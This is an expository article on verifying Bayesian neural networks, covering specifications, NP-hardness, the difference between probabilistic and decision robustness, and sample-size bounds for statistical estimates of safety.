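# Verifying Bayesian neural networks when weights and activations are uncertain

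## Bayesian neural networks and what it means to verify one

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of weights. Each draw from the distribution gives an ordinary network. How closely the drawn networks agree on an input indicates how certain the prediction is. Practitioners have used BNNs in fields including aviation, medicine and civil engineering. The abbreviation BNN also stands for binarized neural networks, which are a separate subject.

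Verifying a neural network means proving that its output stays within safe limits for every input in some range, including untested inputs. For an ordinary network, this is a yes-or-no question. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) defines a distribution of networks, so the proof can concern either the networks drawn from that distribution or the decision based on their averaged prediction.

### The network, layer by layer

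A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies an activation function to the result. For an input $x$ and hidden layers $k = 1, \dots, K$:

$$z^{(0)} = x, \qquad \zeta^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(\zeta^{(k)})$$

The output is one more weighted sum, $f^w(x) = W^{(K+1)} z^{(K)} + b^{(K+1)}$, where $w$ stands for all the weights and biases. In a classifier, the softmax function usually turns these outputs into class probabilities that add up to one.

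The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which leaves positive values unchanged (the unit is "active") and replaces negative ones with zero (the unit is "inactive"). An older choice, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-t})$, smoothly maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without activation functions, the layers together would compute a single linear function.

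Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and no biases:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$
$$z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 3z_2), \quad z_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1 + 2z_2)$$
$$y_1 = z_3, \quad y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4$$

The input $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$ after the first hidden layer, $(4, 1)$ after the second, and the outputs $y_1 = 4$ and $y_2 = -9$. If the outputs are scores for two classes, the network predicts the first class.

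### Verifying a network with fixed weights

A specification is a pair of sets: a set $T$ of inputs and a set $S$ of safe outputs. A fixed network meets the specification if

$$f^w(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in T.$$

In practice, $T$ is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and $S$ is described by a list of linear inequalities.

Much verification work responds to adversarial perturbations, which are small, often imperceptible changes to an input that alter the network's decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. In a specification that rules out such cases around a given image, $T$ contains every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, and $S$ contains every output in which the correct class scores highest. A specification can also express an operating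 rule. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course.

A verification method is sound if the specification holds whenever the method reports that it does. A method is complete if it never returns "unknown" and the specification fails whenever the method reports a failure. Soundness is indispensable for safety, and many practical tools give up completeness to run faster.

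The small network above shows the difference. Suppose both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$ and we want to know whether $y_1$ always stays at or below 6.5. In a simple interval calculation, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between $-2$ and $2$, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y_1$ is at most $2 + 3 \times 2 = 8$. This bound is valid but too loose to settle the question, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on the same inputs and cannot both reach 2 at once. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example uses linear bounds, which keep track of some of that dependence and lower the bound to 7. The true maximum is 6, at the input $(1, -1)$, so the property holds. Both calculations still return "unknown" because their bounds exceed 6.5, and proving the property requires a complete method or a tighter incomplete one.

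Complete methods need a lot of computation because of the ReLUs. Once a solver has fixed each ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear, and linear programming checks the property quickly. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and each of the 45 aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues examined has 300 ReLUs. Their solver avoided most of the combinations by splitting on a ReLU only when necessary.

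No known method avoids the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete: it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. The repaired proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false conditions, and the task is to satisfy at least one condition in every clause. The translation needs two main building blocks:

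- The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$ equals zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be zero forces a real-valued input to behave like a truth value.
- The expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, for inputs of 0 or 1, equals 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. This encodes a clause.

A network assembled from these blocks can reach a chosen output only if the formula has a solution. A fast method for verifying all such networks would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer, but easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

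Strictly, NP-completeness applies to deciding whether some input violates the specification. Deciding whether every input satisfies it, the task that complete verifiers perform, is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes. Smooth activation functions do not make verification easier. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that a computer cannot even evaluate certain sigmoidal functions exactly.

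### From prior to prediction

Ordinary training searches for one good weight vector and discards all the others. Bayesian training keeps every weight vector and gives each a degree of belief. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, the distribution over weights before any data, which is commonly a Gaussian centred on zero. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ consist of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of inputs and labels. The likelihood measures how well a weight vector accounts for them:

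$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Bayes' theorem combines the two into the weight posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have been taken into account:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

For a new input $x^*$, the network's prediction is an average over the weight posterior, known as the posterior predictive:

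$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

Neither integral has a usable closed form for a neural network, because the network is non-linear in $w$, which may have many thousands of components. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior, and three ways of doing so are common in the verification literature.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the weight posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\, dw$. This contains the unknown posterior, so the optimizer works on a related quantity, the evidence lower bound. As Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, sets out, the bound equals

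$$\int q(w) \log \frac{p(w, \mathcal{D})}{q(w)}\, dw = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The term $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound lowers the divergence. When $q$ treats the weights as independent Gaussians, the method stores a mean and a spread for each weight, about twice as many numbers as an ordinary network stores.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It uses gradients to move efficiently through the space of weights, generating a long chain of weight vectors whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the chain grows. The result is a finite collection of sampled networks. Chang considers this family of methods too slow for large models, because every step needs the whole data set and the number of steps grows steeply with the number of weights.

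Dropout began as a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If the random switching stays on at prediction time, repeated passes over the same input give different answers, and one can treat their average as a rough posterior predictive. This takes little computation, but it gives a much cruder family of distributions than the other two methods.

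A proof about a BNN covers the weight distribution that the chosen method produced, not how closely that distribution matches the exact posterior.

### Where uncertainty can enter

Quantities other than the weights can also be uncertain. A proof can treat an uncertain quantity either as random with a known distribution or as an unknown value in a bounded set.

| Source | What is uncertain | Usual model |
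|---|---|---|
| Input | Which input the network will receive | Bounded set, $T$ |
| Weights | Which network best explains the data | Probability, the weight posterior |
| Activations | What value an activation function returns | Probability if the function is random by design; bounded set if a device computes it inexactly |
| Label noise | How far recorded labels stray from the truth | Probability, inside the likelihood |
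| Training data | Whether someone has altered the examples | Bounded set of permitted changes |

The choice between a bounded set and a distribution determines what kind of statement can be proved. A bounded set doesn't specify which of its members are likely, so the proof must hold for the worst of them. This suits inputs chosen by an attacker, who can pick the worst one deliberately. *BaB-prob* (2025) cites several methods that instead model the input as random noise. A distribution supports a weaker statement, such as that a property holds with probability at least 0.95, and that statement is only as reliable as the distribution. Claims about BNNs usually combine the two, with a worst case over inputs and a probability or an average over weights.

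Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe weight uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Label noise is also expressed as a probability, but it is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the process that generated the data and more examples of the same kind will not remove it.

The last row of the table differs somewhat from the others because Bayes' theorem takes $\mathcal{D}$ as given. The weight posterior therefore does not by itself account for poisoning, meaning attacks that tamper with a model at training time. A network trained on a manipulated data set can make predictions with high confidence that result from the manipulation.

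### Why verifiers for fixed networks do not carry over

When the weights are fixed, $W^{(k)}$ contains only known numbers, so every weighted sum is linear in the unknown values that enter the layer. Complete verifiers depend on this linearity. In a BNN the weights also vary, so each term $W_{ij} z_j$ multiplies two unknowns. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* that the layer becomes a quadratic form. The next layer multiplies the result by more unknown weights. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) conclude in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the usual mixed-integer linear programming encoding, which uses a binary variable to record the state of each ReLU, cannot be applied directly to these polynomial terms.

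An example from Batten and colleagues shows that uncertain weights make verification difficult even for a tiny network. The network $f^w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$ has two weights and no biases, and its output must be at most 1 for the single input $x = 1$. If both weights are positive, both ReLUs are active, which would make the problem linear if the weights were fixed. When the weights vary, the network is safe if $w_1 w_2 \le 1$, and the boundary of this region is a curve. The weight pairs $(10,\ 0.1)$ and $(0.1,\ 10)$ are both safe, but their midpoint, $(5.05,\ 5.05)$, gives an output of about 25.5, so no set of linear inequalities can describe the safe region exactly.

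Verifying a Bayesian neural network involves finding the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe, rather than only checking whether one weight vector is safe. This requires integrating the posterior density over the entire region of safe weights, in as many dimensions as there are weights. Even deciding whether a single point belongs to that region is NP-complete in the sense above.

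*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that randomness does not in general make each of those checks easier, even though it might be expected to break up the contrived alignments on which hardness proofs rely. The report starts from worst-case networks with weights between $-1$ and $1$ and adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005). Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on all the perturbed networks. The construction encodes a formula with $m$ clauses so that the gap between safe and unsafe outputs and the combined effect of the noise both grow in proportion to $m$, but the gap grows faster. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. The theorem does not establish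 how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

One workaround is to draw many networks from the posterior and run an existing verifier on each. This works if the approximate posterior is itself a finite collection of samples, as HMC produces, because each sample carries a definite share of the probability. If the approximate posterior is Gaussian, any finite set of weight vectors has probability zero, so checking a thousand draws gives only a statistical estimate. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) takes this approach. A certain bound requires verifying a whole region of weights at once. If the region is a box, the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain activation takes its smallest and largest values at the endpoints of their ranges. Sound bounds therefore take little computation, though they generally loosen from layer to layer.

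## Two guarantees that are easily confused: safe sampled networks and safe averaged decisions

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a BNN on noisy points around the curve $y = x^3$. Each network drawn from the weight posterior is then one possible curve. The specification takes the inputs $T = [-0.2, 0.2]$ and the safe outputs $S = [-5, 5]$, which form a box on the graph. There are several ways to measure how well the BNN respects that box:

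- Probabilistic robustness is the share of curves that stay inside the box across its whole width, where each curve counts according to its posterior probability.
- The pointwise probability is the share of curves that lie between $-5$ and $5$ at one chosen input.
- Decision robustness holds if the average of all the curves stays inside the box.

These measures can disagree completely, and the literature sometimes mistakes one for another.

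### Definitions

Probabilistic robustness is

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w}\big(f^w(x) \in S \ \text{ for every } x \in T\big),$$

where $w$ follows the weight posterior (in practice, the approximate posterior). It is the total probability of the weight vectors that meet the specification as fixed networks. Because it is a number between 0 and 1, users have to choose a threshold above which they will call the BNN safe.

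The measure grew out of a slightly different one. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* defines the probability that some input in $T$ moves a network's output away from its output at a test point $x^*$. A network that misclassifies $x^*$ and all its neighbours in the same way passes this test but fails any specification that requires the correct class. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses the older measure to compare priors on a breast cancer data set, estimating it with a quick gradient-based attack on each of 100 sampled networks. Separate attacks fit the definition, since each network may have a different worst input, but an attack can miss failures and so make the BNN look safer than it is.

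Decision robustness depends on what the system does with the posterior predictive. Bayesian decision theory selects the output with the lowest expected loss:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_{y} \int \mathcal{L}(y, y^*)\, p(y^* \mid x, \mathcal{D})\, dy^*$$

In classification, if all mistakes are equally costly, this is the class with the highest average probability. In regression with squared error, it is the mean output:

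$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{softmax}_i(f^w(x))\big] \quad \text{or} \quad \hat{y}(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[f^w(x)\big]$$

The BNN has decision robustness if $\hat{y}(x) \in S$ for every $x \in T$. For a classifier, $S$ is a set of acceptable classes or a condition on the averaged class probabilities. The answer is yes or no, as it is for a fixed network. A loss that penalizes some mistakes more than others leads to a different decision, which the proof then has to cover. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) uses a close variant that requires the decision to stay within a distance $\gamma$ of the decision at a given test point.

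Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, point out that the average must be over softmax probabilities, not raw class scores, because BNNs make predictions by averaging probabilities. The two averages can favour different classes. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and three equally likely networks in which A's score minus B's score is 9, $-2$ and $-2$. The average difference is about 1.7, which favours A. But the networks give A probabilities of 0.9999, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so the BNN chooses B.

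The pointwise probability is $\mathrm{Prob}_w(f^w(x) \in S)$ for a single input $x$. Its lowest value over $T$ is a worst case over inputs, like the other two measures, but it equals neither of them.

### Why the order of the choices matters

Probabilistic robustness can never exceed the worst pointwise probability:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) \le \inf_{x \in T} \mathrm{Prob}_w\big(f^w(x) \in S\big)$$

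This holds because a network that is safe on all of $T$ is also safe at any single input $x_0$ in $T$. The weight vectors that are safe on all of $T$ are therefore a subset of those that are safe at $x_0$, so $P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) \le \mathrm{Prob}_w(f^w(x_0) \in S)$. Since $x_0$ could be any input in $T$, the inequality also holds for the infimum over $T$. The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues gives this result in its appendix. The printed proof drops a negation, but the result is correct.

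The two sides differ in the order of "for every input" and "with what probability". On the left, an attacker sees the sampled network before looking for an input that breaks it, while on the right the attacker must choose an input before the network is sampled. Seeing the network can only help the attacker, so the left side is never larger than the right.

The two sides are equal if all the networks that fail anywhere in $T$ fail at one shared input. The gap between them grows when different networks fail at different inputs. If $T$ contains only $n$ inputs and each has a failure probability of at most $q$, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least $1 - nq$, because the probability of failing on at least one input is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. This bound is not useful for a box, which contains infinitely many inputs.

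### Examples in which the guarantees part

Suppose $T$ contains ten inputs and the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks. Each network misclassifies exactly one input, and no two networks fail on the same one. No network is right on all ten inputs, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$. Yet nine of the ten networks classify any given input correctly, so the pointwise probability is 0.9 everywhere. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, the average on every input is

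$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The averaged decision is correct on all ten inputs, even though every network behind it is unsafe.

The opposite can also happen. In a task with two classes, suppose that 60% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every input in $T$, and the other 40% give it 0.01. The 60% are right everywhere, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.6$, and the pointwise probability is also 0.6. But the average probability of the correct class is

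$$0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.31,$$

and the BNN chooses the wrong class on every input. A confident minority has outweighed a hesitant majority.

In a task with two classes, no value of $P_{\text{safe}}$ below 1 guarantees that the averaged decision is correct if $S$ requires only that the correct class have the higher probability. For example, if 99% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.501 and the remaining 1% give it 0.001, the average is 0.496 and the decision is wrong.

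The remedy is to include a confidence level in the specification. Let $S$ require that the correct class $c$ receive a probability of at least $a$. The safe networks then contribute at least $a$ each to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero, so for every $x \in T$

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{softmax}_c(f^w(x))\big] \ge a \cdot P_{\text{safe}}(T,S).$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, the average is at least 0.54, which proves the decision correct because any average above 0.5 is enough, whatever the number of classes. Wicker and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that with ten classes, a lower value may also be enough.

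The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues states a similar inequality for the raw outputs of a network, but that inequality holds only if the outputs cannot be negative. Suppose the output must exceed 1, and 90% of the networks return 2 while 10% return $-100$. Then $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, but the mean output is $-8.2$. In regression too, therefore, a few extreme networks can pull the mean out of the safe set. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ is exactly 1 and $S$ is a region bounded by linear inequalities, the mean is also safe, because an average of points in such a region stays inside it.

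Some specifications require the BNN to be uncertain. Wicker and colleagues (2023), for example, require that no class receive an average probability above 0.75 when a BNN is shown a nonsense traffic sign. Suppose two equally likely networks each give 0.99 to a different class. Both exceed the limit, so $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$, but the average is about 0.5 for each of those two classes, which meets the requirement. The BNN's uncertainty comes from disagreement between its networks, which $P_{\text{safe}}$ cannot detect because it is computed by checking each network separately.

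### Which guarantee fits which deployment

The right guarantee depends on how the system turns the posterior into an output.

| How the system makes predictions | What to prove |
|---|---|
| It draws one network and uses it for every input | A high $P_{\text{safe}}$ |
| It draws a new network for each input, independently of that input | A high pointwise probability at every input in $T$ |
| It averages the outputs of the whole posterior | Decision robustness |
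| It takes a majority vote over the whole posterior | A pointwise probability above one half at every input in $T$ |

Suppose a manufacturer draws one weight vector for each device and installs it permanently. An attacker who buys a device can study its network for as long as necessary, and ordinary use may also involve many inputs in $T$. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that the installed network is safe on every input in $T$.

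The situation changes if the system draws a new network for each prediction. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) studies classifiers that do this by selecting a member of a collection at random. The paper stresses that the selection must be independent of the input, so that an attacker cannot influence it. The pointwise probability then applies, but only to a single attempt. If this probability is 0.9 and an attacker can submit the same input ten times, the chance that all ten predictions are safe is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

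Averaging is the standard way to use a BNN, but it does not by itself make the decision safe. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked the labels that BNNs predict from the posterior predictive mean. Even relatively simple attacks succeeded, including against BNNs trained with HMC. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had called BNNs inherently robust.

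Decision robustness concerns the exact average over the posterior. If the posterior is a finite list of HMC samples, a system can compute this average in full. If the posterior is Gaussian, the system has to average a limited number of draws, so its output may differ from the average used in the proof. This difference matters most when two classes are nearly tied. Berrada and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the true expectation and not to a fixed set of sampled weights.

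A system can also fix its random draws before deployment. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a procedure that draws the random values once, stores them and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions. With enough stored draws, the fixed classifier is very likely to perform about as well under attack as the random one. It is also deterministic, so in principle a verifier for fixed networks could check it directly. A proof must specify the voting rule, because in the 60/40 example a majority vote selects the correct class but averaging selects the wrong one.

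### The dispute over probabilistic robustness

Adams and colleagues describe the measure in the 2020 paper as "not directly related to adversarial attacks on the BNN decision". Berrada and colleagues object on similar grounds. They argue that because BNNs average over their weights in practice, it is enough to constrain the prediction separately at each input, which they call "less restrictive and more practical". Their formula for this is the pointwise probability, but the specification they verify concerns the expected softmax. These quantities are different, as the 60/40 example shows.

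In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues use probabilistic robustness as a general measure of how far the networks in a posterior comply with a specification, and decision robustness when a particular decision is at stake. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* had already described its measures as independent of any decision procedure and proposed them for choosing between models. The two sides overlap, since Andrea Patanè and Luca Laurenti co-wrote both *BNN-DP* and the 2020 and 2023 papers.

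The objection is correct for a BNN that averages its predictions, because $P_{\text{safe}}$ alone does not determine whether its decision is safe. The objection does not apply to a system that runs a single sampled network, because there is no averaged decision to attack.

Confusing the two guarantees can mislead researchers when they compare results. Batten and colleagues list the "adversarial robustness problem" of Berrada and colleagues as another name for probabilistic robustness, although Berrada and colleagues say they study a different specification. Both groups tested a network with one hidden layer of 128 units from the 2020 paper, on handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.025. Berrada and colleagues certified 77.2% of the images after cutting off the tails of the weight posterior. Batten and colleagues reported 58.4%, but this is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ averaged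 over images, so the difference between the two percentages does not show which method is better.

A similar slip occurs in the 2023 paper's study of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Wicker and colleagues divided the input space into 1.8 million boxes. They called a box safe if $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.98 and unsafe if it was below 0.05, and found that 74% of the boxes were safe and about 21% were unsafe. Since the system's accuracy was 92%, they concluded that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. But the thresholds apply to sampled networks, not to averaged decisions, and a box with $P_{\text{safe}}$ below 0.05 may still have the correct averaged decision at every point, as in the example with ten networks. The paper also bounds decision robustness directly, but on a coarser set of boxes.

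### Why a value of 0.97 is not a 3% failure rate

Wicker and colleagues (2020) examine a BNN that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. One property requires "climb" to be the top advisory throughout a chosen set of encounters, and they report a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.9701 for it. This is the probability that a network sampled from the posterior satisfies the property across the whole set, so it does not mean that the system gives the wrong advice in 3% of those encounters.

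The reported figure is a lower bound on the probability that a sampled network is safe, so part of the remaining 3% comes from imprecision in the calculation. A tighter method raised the bound for the same property to 0.9867, so the probability of sampling an unsafe network is at most 1.33%.

Even an exact value of 0.97 would describe networks and not encounters. A network belongs to the unsafe 3% if it gives the wrong advice anywhere in $T$, even at a single point. Suppose each unsafe network fails in one of every thousand encounters. The consequences depend on the deployment:

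- If the system draws a new network for each encounter, it fails in about 3 of every 100,000 encounters.
- If it runs one installed network, there is a 97% chance that it never fails in $T$. There is a 3% chance that it fails in one of every thousand encounters, and an attacker who finds the weak spot can make it fail every time.
- If it averages over the posterior, it may never fail. It may also fail in one of every thousand encounters, if the unsafe networks are all confidently wrong at the same points and the safe networks are only barely confident there.

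If every encounter lies in $T$ and the system draws its network independently of the encounter, the inequality limits the probability of failure to at most $1 - P_{\text{safe}}$, or 3%. It gives no such limit outside $T$, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ does not measure how often each encounter occurs. The BNN was 91% accurate on its whole test set, so its overall error rate was about 9%.

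## Estimates from sampled networks, with statistical confidence

To estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$, one can draw networks from the posterior, run a verifier on each, and compute the share that are safe. The estimate's accuracy can be calculated in the same way as an opinion poll's.

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* applies this idea to two properties of a test point $x^*$ and a set of inputs $T$:

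- In the first, a sampled network fails if some input in $T$ moves its softmax output further than a chosen threshold from its output at $x^*$.
- In the second, a sampled network fails if some input in $T$ receives a different class from $x^*$. The method draws the class of $x^*$ at random from the BNN's averaged probabilities. If the BNN is unsure about $x^*$, the drawn class often disagrees with the sampled network, so the robustness is low.

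The first property reflects only uncertainty about the weights, while the second also includes label noise.

### How many networks to draw

Let $p$ be the true probability that a sampled network is safe, and $\hat p_n$ the share of safe networks among $n$ independent draws. The Okamoto bound, which many authors call the Chernoff or Hoeffding bound, limits the chance of a large error:

$$\mathrm{Prob}\big(|\hat p_n - p| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

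Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the estimate, not the size of a perturbation. Setting the right-hand side to at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the numerator is $\ln 40 \approx 3.689$ and the denominator is 0.005, so 738 networks are enough.

| Error $\varepsilon$ | Chance $\delta$ of a larger error | Networks needed |
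|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000001 | 4,284 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 3,800,452 |

Reducing $\delta$ requires few additional networks because the number needed grows only logarithmically with $1/\delta$, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples that number. The study of Dirichlet priors mentioned earlier attacked 100 networks per estimate, which by this formula leaves an error of up to 0.14 at 95% confidence.

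The required number of draws does not depend on the number of weights, because each sampled network contributes a single yes or no to the count. However, the time needed to check each network grows with its size, and for a complete verifier it can grow exponentially.

The formula assumes independent draws. Successive HMC samples depend on each other, but a tester can pick networks at random from the stored chain, and the guarantee then applies to that chain. Like any proof about a BNN, the result concerns the approximate posterior.

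### When every sampled network is safe

If a sampled network fails with probability $q$, then $n$ independent draws all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out only those values of $q$ for which this probability is below 0.05. The largest remaining value is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 20$ is about 3. A clean run of 738 networks therefore permits a failure probability of up to about 0.4%. This is much tighter than the error of 5 percentage points that the general formula allows for the same number of draws.

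The calculation is a one-sided case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends this interval over the Okamoto bound. (Statistical model checking uses random simulations of a system to estimate the probability that it has some property.) For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval needs at most 9,701 samples, while the Okamoto bound needs 18,445.

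*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger difference for networks with fixed weights and random inputs. The goal was 99.9% confidence that an output is safe with probability at least 0.999. Estimating that probability to within 0.001 took 3,800,452 samples. The paper's other method, scenario optimization, checks whether even the worst sampled output is safe, and took 12,510. A simple count with no failures would need 6,905. As the allowed probability of an unsafe output, $q$, shrinks, these two smaller numbers grow in proportion to $1/q$ rather than $1/q^2$, but both methods support the claim only if every sample passes.

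### Stopping early

The Okamoto bound has to cover the worst case, $p = 1/2$. A sharper bound by the mathematician Pascal Massart takes advantage of the fact that estimates vary less when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. For $p = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it requires 3,283 samples, according to Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*. The difficulty is that the bound depends on $p$, the unknown quantity. Their algorithm, which the BNN study adopted, replaces $p$ with a range that narrows as the evidence accumulates:

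1. Draw a network, check it and update the count.
2. Compute a confidence interval that misses $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$.
3. Put the endpoint closest to one half into Massart's bound, together with the remaining error allowance $\delta - \alpha$, to obtain a required sample size. If the interval contains one half, use the Okamoto size.
4. Stop if the number of draws has reached this size or the Okamoto size. Otherwise, return to step 1.

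The algorithm reduces the number of simulations most when the event is rare. In a model of a computer cluster, the service failed with a probability of about 0.0005, and the algorithm needed 462,077 simulations instead of 184,443,973. A follow-up, *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018), reports an average of 971 samples for $p = 0.005$ and 4,095 for $p = 0.05$. For $p = 0.5$, the algorithm did not reduce the number of samples.

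Step 2 raises a statistical problem, because the stated reliability of a 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recomputes the interval after every draw may stop when the results happen to look favourable, and Budde and colleagues explain that such rechecking is generally unsound. They class the Massart method as sound, but they describe it as a two-step procedure that computes one rough interval, fixes the sample size and then finishes. Jegourel and colleagues' correctness argument treats each sample size separately, so it does not fully cover the version that checks after every draw.

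In practice the error seems small. The 2018 experiments repeated the procedure 200 times for each of seven values of $p$. With exact intervals, the estimate fell within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at least 99% of the time, above the 95% target. With a common approximate interval, the rate fell to 92.5% in one case.

Confidence sequences are intervals that, with probability $1 - \alpha$, contain the true value at every sample size at once, so a tester can check them as often as desired. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) uses them to decide how many networks a BNN should average for a prediction. Sampling stops once the lower limit for the leading class exceeds the upper limits for all the others. The leading class then also has the highest probability under the exact average, up to the error probability $\alpha$.

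They tested the rule on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, and allowed up to 200 draws for each. The rule stopped within that limit for 89.9% of the images, and for all of these its class matched the one from a separate average of 1,000 draws. It used 48.6 draws on average, while sampling a fixed number of times took 136 draws per image to reach the same overall agreement of 99.8%. The rule helps a deployed system that cannot compute the exact average because its posterior is Gaussian. The guarantee covers one input at a time, so it does not establish decision robustness over a set $T$.

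### Digits and traffic signs

The BNN study compared HMC, variational inference and dropout. It set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.075 and $\alpha$ to 0.05. For these values, the Okamoto formula requires 292 networks. The Massart bound reduces this to at most 171 if the whole confidence interval lies below 0.1, and to at most 181 if it lies above 0.9.

The first experiment used a verifier on a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes ones from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The verifier bounds a network's outputs over $T$ and returns the inputs that produce the extreme outputs. It was too slow for whole images, so the researchers varied only a small marked patch in each of two images.

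With HMC and variational inference, the estimated robustness declined gradually as the permitted changes grew, and the differences were more pronounced for HMC. With dropout, it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, which means nearly all the sampled networks failed at the same point. The three methods had similar accuracy. The researchers suggest that dropout may understate the uncertainty about the weights.

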